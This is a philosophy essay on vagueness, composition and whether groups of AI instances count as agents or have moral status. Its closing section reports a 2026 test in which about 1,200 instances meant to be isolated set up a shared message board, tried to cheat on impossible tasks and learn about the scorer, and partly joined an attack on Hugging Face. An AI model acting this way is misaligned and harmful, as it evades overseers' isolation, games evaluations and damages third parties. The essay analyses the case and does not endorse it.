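Being a borderline agent differs from being an agent to some degree. If a group measures exactly 40% on a scale of agency, measuring it more precisely would not settle whether it is an agent, because it is unclear where the threshold lies. Magidor's *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness* gives an example with the same structure. Harry is exactly 1.75 meters tall, but "Harry is tall" is arguably borderline. If he were 2 meters tall, the sentence would be definitely true, though "tall" would be just as vague.

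A case can also be uncertain when the predicate is precise. A software company could write into its contracts that a group of instances counts as a single agent once it makes at least half its decisions together. If some of the logs are missing and the share could be anywhere from 47% to 53%, the company lacks the evidence to tell whether the group counts, and better logs would settle the question.

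The share also shouldn't be read as a degree of truth. Some theories of vagueness give sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1. But a group at 80% is an agent on all three meanings, so on such a theory "it is an agent" should presumably be true to degree 1, not 0.8.

The example is unrealistic because it uses a single scale. Suppose we also care about how long a group's aims last, measured by the share that survive from one week to the next. One assembly takes 70% of its decisions together but keeps only 20% of its aims. Another takes 40% together and keeps 60%. If the two measures count equally and an agent needs an average of at least 50, the first assembly scores 45 and the second scores 50, so only the second is an agent. If joint decisions count double, the scores are about 53 and 47, and only the first is. Speakers have not settled on particular weights, so it can be vague which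 of two assemblies is closer to being an agent, as well as whether either is one.

The series also unrealistically gave the borderline zone exact edges, at 30% and 80%. Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, discuss a row of color patches that runs gradually from red to something clearly not red. Finding the last *clearly* red patch is no easier than finding the last red one. Similarly, nobody decided that 30% is an acceptable limit for "agent" and 29% is not. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and Braun and Sider attribute it to vagueness in the words we use to talk about vagueness, such as "clearly" and "legitimate". For a universalist, this doesn't affect what exists, because all the fusions exist no matter where the borderline zone begins.

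### Is the sentence true at 40%?

Theories of vagueness differ over the sentence "the ten make up an agent" in the 40% case. A supervaluationist says that it is neither true nor false, because it is true on the 30% meaning and false on the 50% and 80% meanings. But "either they make up an agent or they don't" is true, because it holds on all three. It is also true that the ten become an agent at some step in the series, since this happens between 20% and 30% on the 30% meaning, between 40% and 50% on the 50% meaning, and between 70% and 80% on the 80% meaning. Because the step is different on each meaning, however, it is not true of any particular step that the ten become an agent there.

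Braun and Sider consider this a serious fault, because we ordinarily expect that if something happens at some step, there is a particular step at which it happens. They keep the precisifications, which they call legitimate disambiguations, and compare vagueness to ambiguity. On their view, a sentence must have a unique meaning to be true or false, and a sentence with a vague word has several. So "the ten make up an agent" is neither true nor false at 40%, and it isn't strictly true at 100% either. At 100% it is *approximately true*, which means true on every legitimate disambiguation. They think that is good enough for ordinary purposes, because people harmlessly ignore vagueness when all the disambiguations agree. At 40% the disambiguations disagree, so we can no longer ignore the vagueness.

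By this standard nearly every sentence in Braun and Sider's own paper is untrue, which sounds self-defeating, but they accept this and say that their theory is approximately true. If you press an engineer on exactly when the ten become an agent, she will probably say that it depends on what you mean by "agent", and one clear advantage of Braun and Sider's theory is that it makes this the right answer.

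An epistemicist thinks that the sentence has a truth value and that nobody can find out which. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that epistemicists must make it credible that hidden cutoffs exist and explain why we can't locate them, or even form a clear idea of what locating one would be like. The second demand is fair here, because it is hard to imagine what an engineer would do to discover that the real cutoff for "agent" is 50%.

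Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, has an answer to the second demand, which Magidor sets out. The meaning of a vague word depends on small details of how people use it. Suppose that the real limit is 30%, so that the ten are an agent at 40%, and that somebody believes they are. If people had used the word slightly differently, the limit might have been 50%, and the same person would have accepted the same sentence when it was false. The belief is therefore true by luck and doesn't count as knowledge. (Magidor has criticized this explanation elsewhere, but sets her criticism aside here.)

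These theories differ over what to say about a case whose facts we already know. None of them affects how many fusions there are or what the instances do.

### If "agent" can have a hidden cutoff, why can't composition?

Epistemicism raises a difficulty for the universalist. If being an agent can have an unknowable cutoff between 20% and 30%, perhaps composition has an unknowable cutoff too. In the earlier series, the writer and the tester might begin to compose something with the 412th message of the day, though nobody could know which message it was. The argument from vagueness rejects a sharp cutoff for composition as arbitrary, but an epistemicist already accepts one for "bald". Sider conceded in a footnote to *Four-Dimensionalism* that people who are happy with the epistemic view may also be happy with a sharp cutoff for composition.

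Magidor thinks this objection confuses two senses of "sharp cutoff". In one sense, a series has a sharp cutoff if the word applies to one case and not to its neighbor. Epistemicists believe every vague word has such cutoffs. In the other sense, which Sider's argument uses, the word must *definitely* apply to one case and *definitely* fail to apply to its neighbor. Epistemicists don't believe "bald" or "agent" has cutoffs of this second kind. In the ten-instance series, the last definite non-agent is at 20% and the first definite agent is at 80%, with five borderline cases between them, even if the real limit is 30%. So an epistemicist can agree with Sider that no series contains a sharp cutoff of the second kind.

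Magidor does find a way for epistemicists to resist the argument, but at a different step, the one from borderline composition to a borderline number of things. Take two atoms, and suppose that both of these conditionals are definite: if there are at least three things, the atoms compose something, and if there are fewer than three, they don't. Sider needs to infer that if it is borderline whether the atoms compose something, it is borderline whether there are three things. According to Magidor, the inference relies on a principle called *Distribution*:

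If "p" is definite and "if p then q" is definite, then "q" is definite.

Given Distribution, if it were definite whether there are at least three things, it would be definite whether the atoms compose something. Since it isn't definite whether they do, the number of things can't be definite either.

Nearly everyone accepts Distribution, including Williamson, but Magidor argues that epistemicists of his kind should not. Let *n* be the real cutoff for "tall" in meters, and consider three sentences:

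1. "Tall" refers to being over *n* meters in height.
2. If "tall" refers to being over *n* meters in height, then people are tall just in case they are over *n* meters.
3. People are tall just in case they are over *n* meters.

The second sentence is definite, because anyone who understands it can know it. The third is a typical borderline sentence. Distribution therefore fails if the first is definite. Magidor argues that it is, though nobody knows it to be true. On her account, we test whether a truth is borderline by holding fixed whatever makes it true and asking whether a small change in usage could still have made the sentence false. The way people use "tall" makes the first sentence true. If we hold that fixed, "tall" keeps its meaning and the sentence stays true.

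She also constructs a case in which the principle fails for composition itself. Two atoms are 1.05 millimeters apart, and nothing else exists. Speakers insist above all that the atoms compose something if and only if there are at least three objects. They also think that things compose something when they are close enough, and the only acceptable cutoffs for "close enough" are 1 millimeter and 1.1 millimeters. Since there are only two objects, the 1-millimeter cutoff fits usage best, and the atoms compose nothing. But in a very similar situation, there is a third object in the same place as the two atoms. The 1.1-millimeter cutoff fits usage best there, so speakers who said "the atoms compose nothing" would be wrong, although the distance is the same. The sentence is therefore borderline in the original situation, even though there are definitely two objects in it.

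Magidor's case depends on a good deal of stipulation, and she doesn't claim that composition works like this. She offers the case to show how the principle might fail and to put the burden of proof on Sider. An epistemicist who believes in restricted composition therefore has a reply, though it is much more complicated than "we already accept sharp cutoffs".

A universalist can answer that hidden cutoffs are tolerable for "agent" for a reason that doesn't apply to composition. Korman distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. The properties of having 100,000 hairs or fewer and of having 99,999 or fewer both exist, and neither is arbitrary. It is arbitrary only that "bald" stands for one and not the other. Likewise, a group can take 30% of its decisions together, or 50%, and we happen to use "agent" with one of these limits. If we used it with another, the same groups would still have done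 the same things. In the case of composition, though, how we use a word can't explain why a 412th message would bring a new object into existence.

An epistemicist might say that the word "compose" has the same kind of hidden linguistic cutoff. But then there should be objects on both sides of the cutoff that the rival meanings classify differently. *Almost‐Ontology* (Kurtsal 2014) makes this point about ordinary objects. If "bicycle" has an unknowable limit, there must be things just outside it that are almost bicycles. "Almost a bicycle" is also vague, so there must be further things just outside *its* limit. Epistemicism therefore leads to far more objects than common sense recognizes, so it would not help someone who adopted it to avoid strange fusions.

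The strength of the universalist's answer depends on how bad it would be for the world itself to contain an arbitrary cutoff, and Nolan's doubts about that apply here too. John Hawthorne has suggested that two cases may look almost identical in their microphysics and still differ in an important way at a higher level, in which case a cutoff between them would not be arbitrary. The answer also assumes that one candidate meaning of "agent" can be better than another only by fitting our usage better. If one of these meanings marked a real division in the world, the limit for "agent" would not depend only on how people talk.

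## When vagueness about agents does matter

Some words probably do stand for a real division in the world, and "gold" is a good candidate. An atom of gold has 79 protons and an atom of mercury has 80, and no atom falls in between. If "agent" were like "gold", at most one of the limits 30%, 50% and 80% would be right, and people who disagreed about them would not just be choosing between equally good meanings.

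### If agency is a natural kind

Sider uses this idea in a second argument that "there is" cannot be vague, which does not depend on domains:

1. A vague word has several precisifications.
2. A word that stands for a unique natural kind does not.
3. "There is", used without restriction, stands for a unique natural kind.
4. So "there is" is not vague.

Step 2 depends on Lewis's account of how words get their meanings. Lewis thought that a word means whichever candidate best combines fit with the way people use the word and naturalness, meaning how closely it follows real divisions in the world. Precisifications are candidates that tie for best. Limits of 100 and 101 hairs fit our use of "bald" about equally well, and neither is more natural. But if one candidate fits our use well and is far more natural than anything else that fits, there is no tie and so no vagueness. Sider calls such a candidate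 a unique natural kind. He admits he has no further argument for step 3, though he thinks it goes well with a picture of the world as a ready-made domain of objects.

We can also replace "there is" with "is an agent". If agency is a unique natural kind, none of the eleven cases in the ten-instance series is borderline. Either the ten are an agent in every case, even when they ignore the common memory, or they are never an agent, even when they take every decision through it, or there is a sharp cutoff at which a slightly larger share of joint decisions turns a non-agent into an agent. Since we can construct a gradual series between almost any two assemblies, someone who rejects the cutoff has to say that every fusion of instances is an agent or that none is.

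Most people would prefer the cutoff. They could not defend it as universalists defend hidden cutoffs for "agent", by saying that only our choice of words is arbitrary, but a cutoff that follows a real division need not be arbitrary. Water cools gradually but freezes at a particular temperature, where many of its other properties also change. The ten instances might behave similarly. They might keep undoing each other's work until the share reached 60%, then start catching each other's mistakes, so that errors suddenly became rare. An engineer could run the series and look for such a jump. Finding only smooth changes would be a good reason to doubt that agency is a unique natural kind.

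Rejecting the cutoff as arbitrary is not enough to show that every assembly is an agent. Snapper's *Why the Vagueness Argument is Unsound* (2010) gives a reason to distrust arguments of this form. Snapper's main objection, like Magidor's, is to the step from borderline composition to a borderline number of things. A vague sentence can entail a precise one, as "Bill is bald" entails "Bill is identical to Bill". Snapper also describes an argument for universalism that uses higher-order vagueness and needs no numerical sentences. It seems to work, but a parody of it would prove "unrestricted baldness".

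The paper mentions this parody without spelling it out, but one version might go like this. Arrange people in a row by how much hair they have, starting with those who have none. There is no sharp cutoff between the definitely bald and the borderline cases, or between the borderline cases and everyone else, because any such cutoff would be arbitrary. So there is no point in the row where anything changes, and since the people at the front are bald, everyone is. This conclusion is absurd, so we should not trust the same reasoning about composition.

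Replacing "bald" with "agent" in Snapper's parody gives an equally bad argument that the tester and the menu translator together are an agent. We can answer it by pointing to borderline agents and admitting that the range of borderline cases has no sharp limits either. Anyone who thinks agency is a unique natural kind gives up this answer and has to insist on a sharp line between agents and non-agents. The parody is not an objection to Sider's natural-kind argument, because nobody thinks baldness is a natural kind.

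Agency is probably not a unique natural kind. Such a kind has to be highly natural, and no other natural candidate can fit our use of the word to any significant degree. Agency seems to fail the second requirement, because a group can meet either of the two families of conditions while failing the other, as the random dictator and median voting showed. Even if each family matched a real division, there would be two natural candidates for "agent" instead of one.

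A word can name a kind in the ordinary biological sense and still be vague. Dorr and Hawthorne (2024), in *Personites, Plenitude, and Intrinsicality*, point out that each precisification of "rabbit" is highly unnatural and would be very hard to single out, yet a community that lives among rabbits can easily acquire a vague word for them. They also think there is strong pressure to regard "is an agent" as *semantically plastic*, which means that tiny differences in how people use it would change what it stands for. If they are right, "agent" is much more like "rabbit" than like "gold".

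### If an agent has to be conscious

Neither List's definition of an agent nor the best-response test mentions consciousness. But some people, like Velasquez, think that real intentions require a conscious mind. On their view, any vagueness in "conscious" carries over to "agent", though it is controversial whether "conscious" is vague.

"Conscious" here means that there is something it is like to be the thing in question. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains Blog, separates this from being awake, which comes in degrees. A patient may be only partly awake as an anesthetic takes effect, but there is still definitely something it is like to be that patient. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of a book by Michael Tye, expresses the same intuition by comparing consciousness to a light, since "a dim light is still a definite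 light". A borderline conscious creature is much harder to describe than a borderline bald man, because as soon as we imagine what the creature's experience is like, we have imagined a creature that is conscious.

Michael Antony has developed this worry in detail, and so has Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*. Simon starts from the principle that every borderline case has a positive description that would show any competent speaker what makes it borderline. "He has 100 hairs" does this for "bald". Simon then uses the claim that we can conceive of zombies, creatures physically just like us but without experience. He argues that if zombies are conceivable, no positive description could show that a creature is borderline conscious. For example, however detailed a physical description of a creature's nerves is, we can still conceive of the creature as fully conscious or as a zombie, so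 the description doesn't seem to show that it is borderline. A critic could reject the principle, or say that zombies are conceivable only because we don't understand how brains produce experience.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline Consciousness*, argues instead that consciousness is vague. He lists four options: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp boundary somewhere in the apparent continuum between conscious and nonconscious systems, or consciousness is vague. He thinks anyone with a mainstream naturalist view should reject the first three. He also thinks it is unfair to demand that we imagine borderline consciousness from the inside, since we could succeed only by imagining a definite case.

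Lewis and Sider faced much the same options for composition and were left with "always" and "never", whereas Schwitzgebel is left with borderline cases of consciousness. Anyone who agrees with Simon that consciousness has no borderline cases, and with Schwitzgebel that it has no sharp boundary, must conclude that either everything is conscious or nothing is.

For the ten instances, the dispute affects which cases are borderline. Suppose that a group must be conscious to be an agent, and must also take enough of its decisions together, where the acceptable limits are still 30%, 50% and 80%. Suppose too that Simon is right and that the fusion of the ten becomes conscious just as the share rises from 60% to 70%. Without the consciousness requirement, the ten were borderline agents in all five cases from 30% to 70%. Now they are definitely not agents from 30% to 60%, because they are not conscious.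 Only the 70% case is still borderline, because there they are conscious and meet two of the three limits. No one could move the line between 60% and 70% by rewriting a contract or redefining a word, and it is not clear that anyone could find it by reading the logs.

If Schwitzgebel is right instead, there may be a range of shares, say from 50% to 80%, in which it is indeterminate whether the ten are conscious. This indeterminacy doesn't affect how many fusions there are, so in that sense it is as harmless as the vagueness of "bald". But while we can draw a line for "bald" wherever it suits us, we would feel much less free to stipulate that a group in the gray zone cannot suffer.

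If "conscious" is an exact predicate, numerical sentences also become relevant again. We can take the sentence that says there are exactly two concrete things and reinterpret C to mean "conscious". The new sentence still contains no vague word, so the number of conscious things in a laboratory must be definite. If the ten-instance team is conscious, then a definite number of its 1,023 fusions are conscious, and the fusion of all ten may not be the only one.

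Dorr and Hawthorne mention a way to soften this. Perhaps fundamental features of experience belong to events, and each of these events has exactly one subject, but it is vague which object "subject" picks out. It could then be definite that pain is occurring in the server room but vague which of several overlapping fusions is in pain. This view is compatible with the intuition about the light, but not with Simon's thesis as he states it, because his thesis is about creatures and at least some of these fusions would be borderline cases of conscious things.

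### Nine of the ten

When the share reaches 100%, all ten instances make every decision through the common memory and plan, and so do any nine of them. If we apply the limits from the ten-instance series literally, every fusion of two or more instances is an agent, including the ten fusions of nine, for a total of 1,013 agents.

The best-response test doesn't clearly avoid this. If the ten together always choose what best serves some aim, then any nine of them choose what best serves it, given what the tenth does, because any improvement the nine could make alone is also available to the ten. The nine may still fail the full test, because it requires a best response in every context, including those in which somebody has reprogrammed the tenth instance. But in a well-run team, the other nine would notice the reprogramming and adjust.

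Whether the near-duplicates count as agents matters more if agents have moral status, meaning roughly that they have interests or rights others must take into account. Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly for people, and for duplicates that exist for less time rather than having fewer members. *Perdurantism, Fecklessness + the Veil* describes something exactly like a person except that it stops existing an hour earlier. Universalists who believe in temporal parts think such things exist, since they are fusions of some of a person's stages.

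Eric Olson raised the worry in 2010 and called these things subpeople. Mark Johnston developed it at length in 2016 and 2017 and called them personites. Eklund (2019) explains in *The existence of personites* that if personites have moral status, the consequences are alarming. Somebody who works hard for years toward a goal imposes the work on personites that will not exist when the reward comes. Punishing a criminal also punishes personites that began only after the crime. Johnston writes that punishment is then "always collective punishment", and that the consequences may even be disastrous. Olson calls them only troubling, and suggests that a utilitarian who maximizes total welfare could accept them calmly. Johnston replies that if time has smallest units, people who live longer have more personites, so this utilitarian would have to favor helping them for that reason alone. If time is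 continuous, one person has as many personites as a million people do.

The same problem arises in space for AI teams. If every fusion of two or more instances in a fully integrated team has moral status, a team of ten contains 1,013 such fusions and a team of thirty contains 1,073,741,793. Tripling the team multiplies the number of claims on us by about a million. A utilitarian who counted all these claims would have to favor enormous teams over everybody else, just as Johnston's utilitarian had to favor the old.

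### Why should a personite have moral status?

Olson assumes that subpeople have mental states. Johnston argues from the fact that personites are, in themselves, just like possible people. Dorr and Hawthorne reconstruct his argument with three premises. They use *intrinsic profile* to mean a complete description of what a thing is like, regardless of its surroundings.

- *Compatibility*: many personites have an intrinsic profile that a person could have.
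- *Universality*: necessarily, every person has moral status.
- *Intrinsicality*: if something lacks moral status, its intrinsic profile guarantees that it does.

Suppose one of these personites lacks moral status. By Intrinsicality, nothing with its profile could have moral status. So by Universality, nothing with its profile could be a person. But by Compatibility, a person could have exactly this profile. The personite therefore has moral status, and so do many others.

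Dorr and Hawthorne accept that people are surrounded by countless objects that are metaphysically on a par with them, but deny that any of the others need be a person. There can be exactly one person in Mark Johnston's chair even though our use of "person" hardly seems precise enough to single out one object. Our use of "Mark Johnston" is no more precise, and only one thing is identical to Mark Johnston. "Person" has many precisifications, and on each of them exactly one object in the chair is a person, though a different object on each. So "there is exactly one person in the chair" is true on every precisification, even though for many objects it is unsettled whether they are that person.

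This blocks the careless inference from many candidates to many people, but it doesn't yet answer the argument, which doesn't include the claim that personites are people. Dorr and Hawthorne answer it by rejecting Compatibility. They believe that many objects can share the same matter and location while differing in what could have happened to them. One of their examples is an object that coincides with a man called Mark until he first visits Budapest, and that could not have survived the visit. If Mark had been vaporized as he arrived, he and this object would have coincided for their whole lives. The object still would not have been a person, because the only person there would have been Mark, who could have visited Budapest.

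To generalize from this example, they argue that being a particular thing is one of that thing's intrinsic properties, so that only Mark could have Mark's intrinsic profile. They add the assumption that whatever is a person could not have existed without being one. Now take something that is not a person, and suppose that it could have been one. In the situation where it is a person, it is necessarily a person if it exists. On the standard logic of necessity that they use here, what could have been necessary is actually true. So the thing is a person already, which contradicts what we started with. A non-person therefore never has a profile that a person could have. (They also give weaker versions of the assumption, for readers who think that a chimpanzee could have been upgraded into a person.)

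Dorr and Hawthorne question the argument that personites must have nearly as much moral status as people because they are so similar to them. They compare it to reasoning about a $20 banknote. Countless things largely overlap the note and resemble it in every underlying respect, but it would be silly to conclude that countless things are worth at least $19. Something has to be a banknote to have monetary value in the first place, and perhaps something has to be a person, or at least have a mind, to have any moral status.

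### Does this work for teams?

The claim about uniqueness carries over fairly well. Several things could be the research team, including the fusion of the ten instances and the larger fusion that also contains the memory file, but we can let exactly one of them count on each precisification of "agent". The rule that excludes the others has to be weaker than the one for people, who almost never overlap. A subcommittee of nine can be an agent inside a committee of ten, with aims that the committee opposes, so we can't say that no agent is part of another. We might instead say that a fusion doesn't count as a further agent if its decisions are only its share of a larger group's decisions. On this rule, there is one agent when the ten do everything together, and there can be two if nine of them start making decisions separately.

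Existing definitions of agency don't include such a rule. Dorr and Hawthorne discuss a similar problem with other definitions. One dictionary defines a lake as a large body of water surrounded by land. Taken literally, this might imply that Lake Ontario coincides with many other lakes, including the collection of water molecules currently in it. They say that typical statements of functionalism about the mind have the same fault, because they seem to imply that every conscious being has many conscious near-duplicates. They conclude that we should be careful when defining ordinary words, and doubt that we should infer that there is more than one lake.

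Dorr and Hawthorne's case against Compatibility is much harder to transfer to group agents. Suppose the laboratory had never launched the tenth instance, and the other nine had done exactly what they in fact do, perhaps because somebody else sent them the tenth's messages. The nine would then have been a complete team. Their fusion would have been the same object and, as far as one can tell, the same on the inside. So the fusion of nine seems to have a profile that a group agent could have. Dorr and Hawthorne find it plausible that nothing can stop being a person unless something changes within its boundaries. But adding a tenth instance can stop nine from being the whole team without changing anything within their boundaries.

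The assumption that a person could not have existed without being a person also doesn't carry over well to fusions, because a universalist thinks the fusion of the instances could easily have existed without ever becoming an agent.

Dorr and Hawthorne would probably reply that the team was always a different object from the fusion, though in the same place. The team could have had eight members or eleven, and when the tenth instance joins the nine, it grows. This is a good reply for someone who thinks instances constitute a team, especially someone who accepts a principle like constitutional plenitude. But it isn't available to a universalist who keeps the rule that the same parts make up only one thing. Dorr and Hawthorne themselves say that Johnston's arguments are a very serious problem for people who deny that distinct objects can coincide throughout their existence.

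Such a universalist still has some options. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, argues that Johnston's arguments succeed if a person is a whole series of temporal stages but fail if a person is a single stage. That may deal with duplicates that are too short-lived, but the fusion of nine instances differs from the team at every moment, so it would need a separate answer. *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) defends the view that our beliefs about ourselves help to determine our boundaries in space and time. This idea is more promising for teams. If the shared memory lists ten members and all ten act on the list, that would be some reason to take the fusion of ten, rather than the fusion of nine, as the agent.

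One could also allow agency to depend on a thing's surroundings. This isn't odd when the question is only who makes up a decision-making body. Nine people who form a whole committee become only part of it when a tenth member joins. Johnston finds the same move unacceptable for moral status, because he can't see how things outside a being could determine whether it matters morally. It would be strange if the fusion of nine instances had a moral claim on us and lost it because a tenth instance joined them, although the universalist might say that the claim then belongs to the fusion of ten.

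Appealing to naturalness would not help much. The fusion of the whole team might be more natural than the fusion of nine of its members, but Eklund argues that this kind of difference has no direct bearing on what matters morally. Biologically defined people may be more useful in scientific explanations than psychologically defined ones, but it does not follow that psychologically defined people count for less.

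Finally, one can accept that the near-duplicates have moral status but deny that the consequences are so bad. *Johnston versus Johnston* (2022) argues that an ethical theory can be plausible even if it gives personites the same status as people. Defenders of such a theory would need to explain why counting people in the ordinary way is such a good guide to what we should do. Dorr and Hawthorne tentatively suggest measuring how much room a cluster of similar beings takes up in a space of similarities, so that each person's cluster counts about equally. A similar measure could treat a thirty-instance AI team as one large cluster instead of a billion separate claims.

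### When a vague word affects what we owe

Dorr and Hawthorne find one argument that causes trouble specifically because "person" is vague. It assumes that each use of the word refers to exactly one property, and that a tiny change in usage would have made it refer to another. The same should then be true of names and pronouns, and perhaps of attention and love. If so, in most situations very like ours, parents would have loved objects that only overlap their children. It would be bizarrely self-congratulatory to think we were lucky enough to love the right objects, so it seems better to say that all of them are fitting objects of love. That would give them one kind of moral status, and they might have others.

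To avoid this conclusion, Dorr and Hawthorne adopt a pluralist view on which each use of "person" refers to many candidates at once, and "love" and "moral status" do too, in a coordinated way. "People are what we love" is then true however we make the words precise. They regard the problem as a surprising argument for pluralism. If they are right, even someone who thinks the vagueness of "person" is entirely in language may have to choose a theory of reference to avoid multiplying the things we have duties to.

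For AI teams, this vagueness matters only if a group agent can have moral status. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) argues that only conscious things can be better or worse off. If that is right and moral status requires the capacity to be better or worse off, then a team that is definitely not conscious has no moral status, and neither do its near-duplicates. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues instead that autonomy can give something moral status even if nothing is good or bad for it. An autonomous team might then have moral status without being conscious, and it would matter whether the fusion of nine is autonomous too.

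An engineer might call the ten instances an agent because they share a view of the world and act on it, or because a single set of aims predicts what they do. In either case, she can leave the borderline cases unsettled. She can report the share of joint decisions or the size of the prediction error, and her report will leave out nothing about the team except a choice of words. If by "agent" she means something conscious, it is disputed whether the vagueness is harmless, since Simon and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether consciousness can have borderline cases. It is also disputed if she means something with moral status. Shutting down one of the ten might then wrong one being or hundreds, and it is hard to believe that the difference is only a matter of how people use a word.

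## Classifying and counting multi-agent AI systems

Engineers, companies and courts must classify groups of AI instances before these disputes are settled, and real groups are much less orderly than ten instances with a common plan. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, about 1,200 instances that the company had meant to keep isolated found a way to write to one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of the instances then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

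Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had far more text than they could read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI systems. They warn that this may have made the instances look better coordinated than they were.

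### How the instances worked together

Each instance had its own task, and many tasks were impossible. Instances with an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat. On July 8 one of them, which later named itself PHASEONE10841, found that it could leave messages where other instances would see them, and it asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 instances were using this message board.

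The instances soon developed conventions. They gave themselves names, began their messages with the same two letters and added an address for replies. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan, and only the "owner" of a shared resource was allowed to change it. On July 9 an instance set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. Another had the same idea about five hours later, and this time others adopted it. After one instance accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of July 13.

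None of the coordinators ran everything. About ten hours after the board began, PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a new instance with the same task and a much larger budget. This successor sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of their work. In a random sample of 30 instances, 9 had received work that originated with the successor. Even so, other instances were the main coordinators of the attack.

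Some instances agreed to experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. One reasoned, "We should obey collective," then tried to delay the experiment for two hours, and apparently went ahead after another instance pressed it to keep its word. The conventions didn't always work this well. One instance announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and proceeded because none arrived.

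Around 1:30 a.m. on July 12, many of the instances, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. Activity on the board fell sharply.

### Three candidates for the agent

If every instance has some part of its own, 1,200 instances have 2¹²⁰⁰ − 1 fusions, or about 10³⁶¹. This total includes fusions of instances that never ran at the same time, which are hard to accept without temporal parts, but excluding them would still leave far too many to examine. Almost none of these objects is of interest. Three fusions that might be are those of everyone who used the board, of the participants in the attack, and of the participants with the board itself.

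We can test these multi-agent systems against List's three conditions (representation, motivation and action), and ask whether they had a procedure for making decisions and whether they lasted.

| | All users of the board | Participants in the attack | Participants plus the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Individual beliefs, many of them shared | Individual beliefs, many of them shared | Also a common record that newcomers could read |
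| Motivation | Passing impossible tasks, by various means | Mainly learning how the scoring worked | The same, plus assignments on record |
| Action | Several separate projects | One project with a division of labor | The same |
| Decision procedure | Holds and vetoes, unevenly obeyed | Coordinators who handed out work | The same, with the rules on record |
| Persistence | About five days, with heavy turnover | Two or three days | As long as instances use the board |

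The instances in the first row generally believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but OpenAI used no such scorer. About 95% of these instances ran on the same model, and all of them could read the same published description of the test. Each could have formed the belief by itself, just as people on a wet street can each conclude that it is raining, so the shared belief is little evidence of a group belief.

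The instances' theories about resets are better evidence. Their software environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and in an early message one instance blamed a shortage of memory. Other instances then reported resets that had happened with plenty of memory free, and the theory lost support. Later, one instance built an automatic log to collect more data. The correction came from many instances and stayed on the board, where later instances could find it. If there is a collective agent here, this is a reason to count the board as part of it.

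It is harder to say whether the group had a goal of its own. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons that 100 instances gave as they joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the collective. The investigators did not check the classifications carefully. The participants score 97% for unity if we measure it by shared aims, but 25% if we measure it by how many joined as part of a joint plan, which is below the lowest of the three limits in the ten-instance series.

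An agent with many tasks should be willing to sacrifice one for the rest. The risky experiments resemble such sacrifices, but on the whole they look more like generosity among individuals than like a collective weighing its losses against its gains. One instance agreed to end its run for an experiment with a very large budget left, but it had already decided that its own chances might be close to zero, so it didn't think it was giving up much. The instance that first proposed one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing, because the risk to its task seemed too high for the benefit.

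None of the three candidates does well on decision procedures. Small teams could sometimes reach decisions. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. But the instances had no way to settle disputes between teams or to form a view on behalf of everyone. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply to the whole group because no rule combined the instances' judgments into a group judgment.

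The fall in activity after the July 12 shutdown is hard to interpret because so many other instances stopped at the same time as the coordinators. If the shutdown had removed only the coordinators, it would have been a good test of persistence, since a group agent might have appointed new ones. After July 13, another set of instances rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages, so part of the organization continued after most of its members had stopped.

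If the board is part of the agent, it seems wrong to leave out the 500 or so users who didn't join the attack, since they wrote on it too. The fusion of all the users with the board is therefore a better candidate than any of the three. A universalist accepts without further argument that this fusion exists, and so does the fusion of the participants with only the messages about the attack (about 60% of all messages on the afternoon of July 11).

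### More than an aggregate, less than a corporation

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) distinguishes the message board, a place to store text, from "the Board", a social entity that came into being as AI instances used the message board. Grinbaum gives four reasons for believing in such an entity: nobody deliberately created it, its projects and conventions survived when individual instances stopped, it was a single entity with different roles inside it, and its prescriptions changed what individual instances did.

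The fourth reason is that the instances produced the conventions together, and the conventions then constrained each of them from outside. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence, and says that queues and markets also constrain the people who form them. In one case, an instance asked the board whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to some data. Another instance vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first apparently obeyed.

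Grinbaum concludes that these features establish "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The Board had porous boundaries and a changing membership. It had no unified decision procedure and no mechanism for holding it responsible.

This conclusion could be a discovery about the Board, a description of a borderline case, or a choice about how to use the word "agent". The claim that the Board was more than an aggregate is a discovery, because it would have been false if the instances had ignored each other's messages. So is the claim that the Board had no unified decision procedure, which a longer search of the logs could in principle refute.

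But we can't conclude "less than corporate agency" from this without choosing a definition of corporate agency. On Pettit's later account, a corporate agent needs someone with the authority to speak for it, so the Board clearly was not one. List's three conditions are less demanding, and the Board came much closer to meeting them.

Something can fall between two categories without being a borderline case of either. A motorcycle falls between a bicycle and a car, but it is clearly neither. The Board seems to be a borderline agent by List's standard, because he doesn't specify how many members must rely on a common record before that record contains the group's beliefs, or how reliably they must act on it. By Pettit's standard, the Board is clearly not an agent.

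The title of Grinbaum's paper refers to an ancient story in which two hundred angels become a group by swearing an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum thinks people make sense of gradual processes by retelling them as founding events like this one, although nobody has found such an event in the logs. A universalist can agree that the process was gradual, because on that view the agents' fusion already existed and only became more organized by degrees, so any founding date is a matter of choice.

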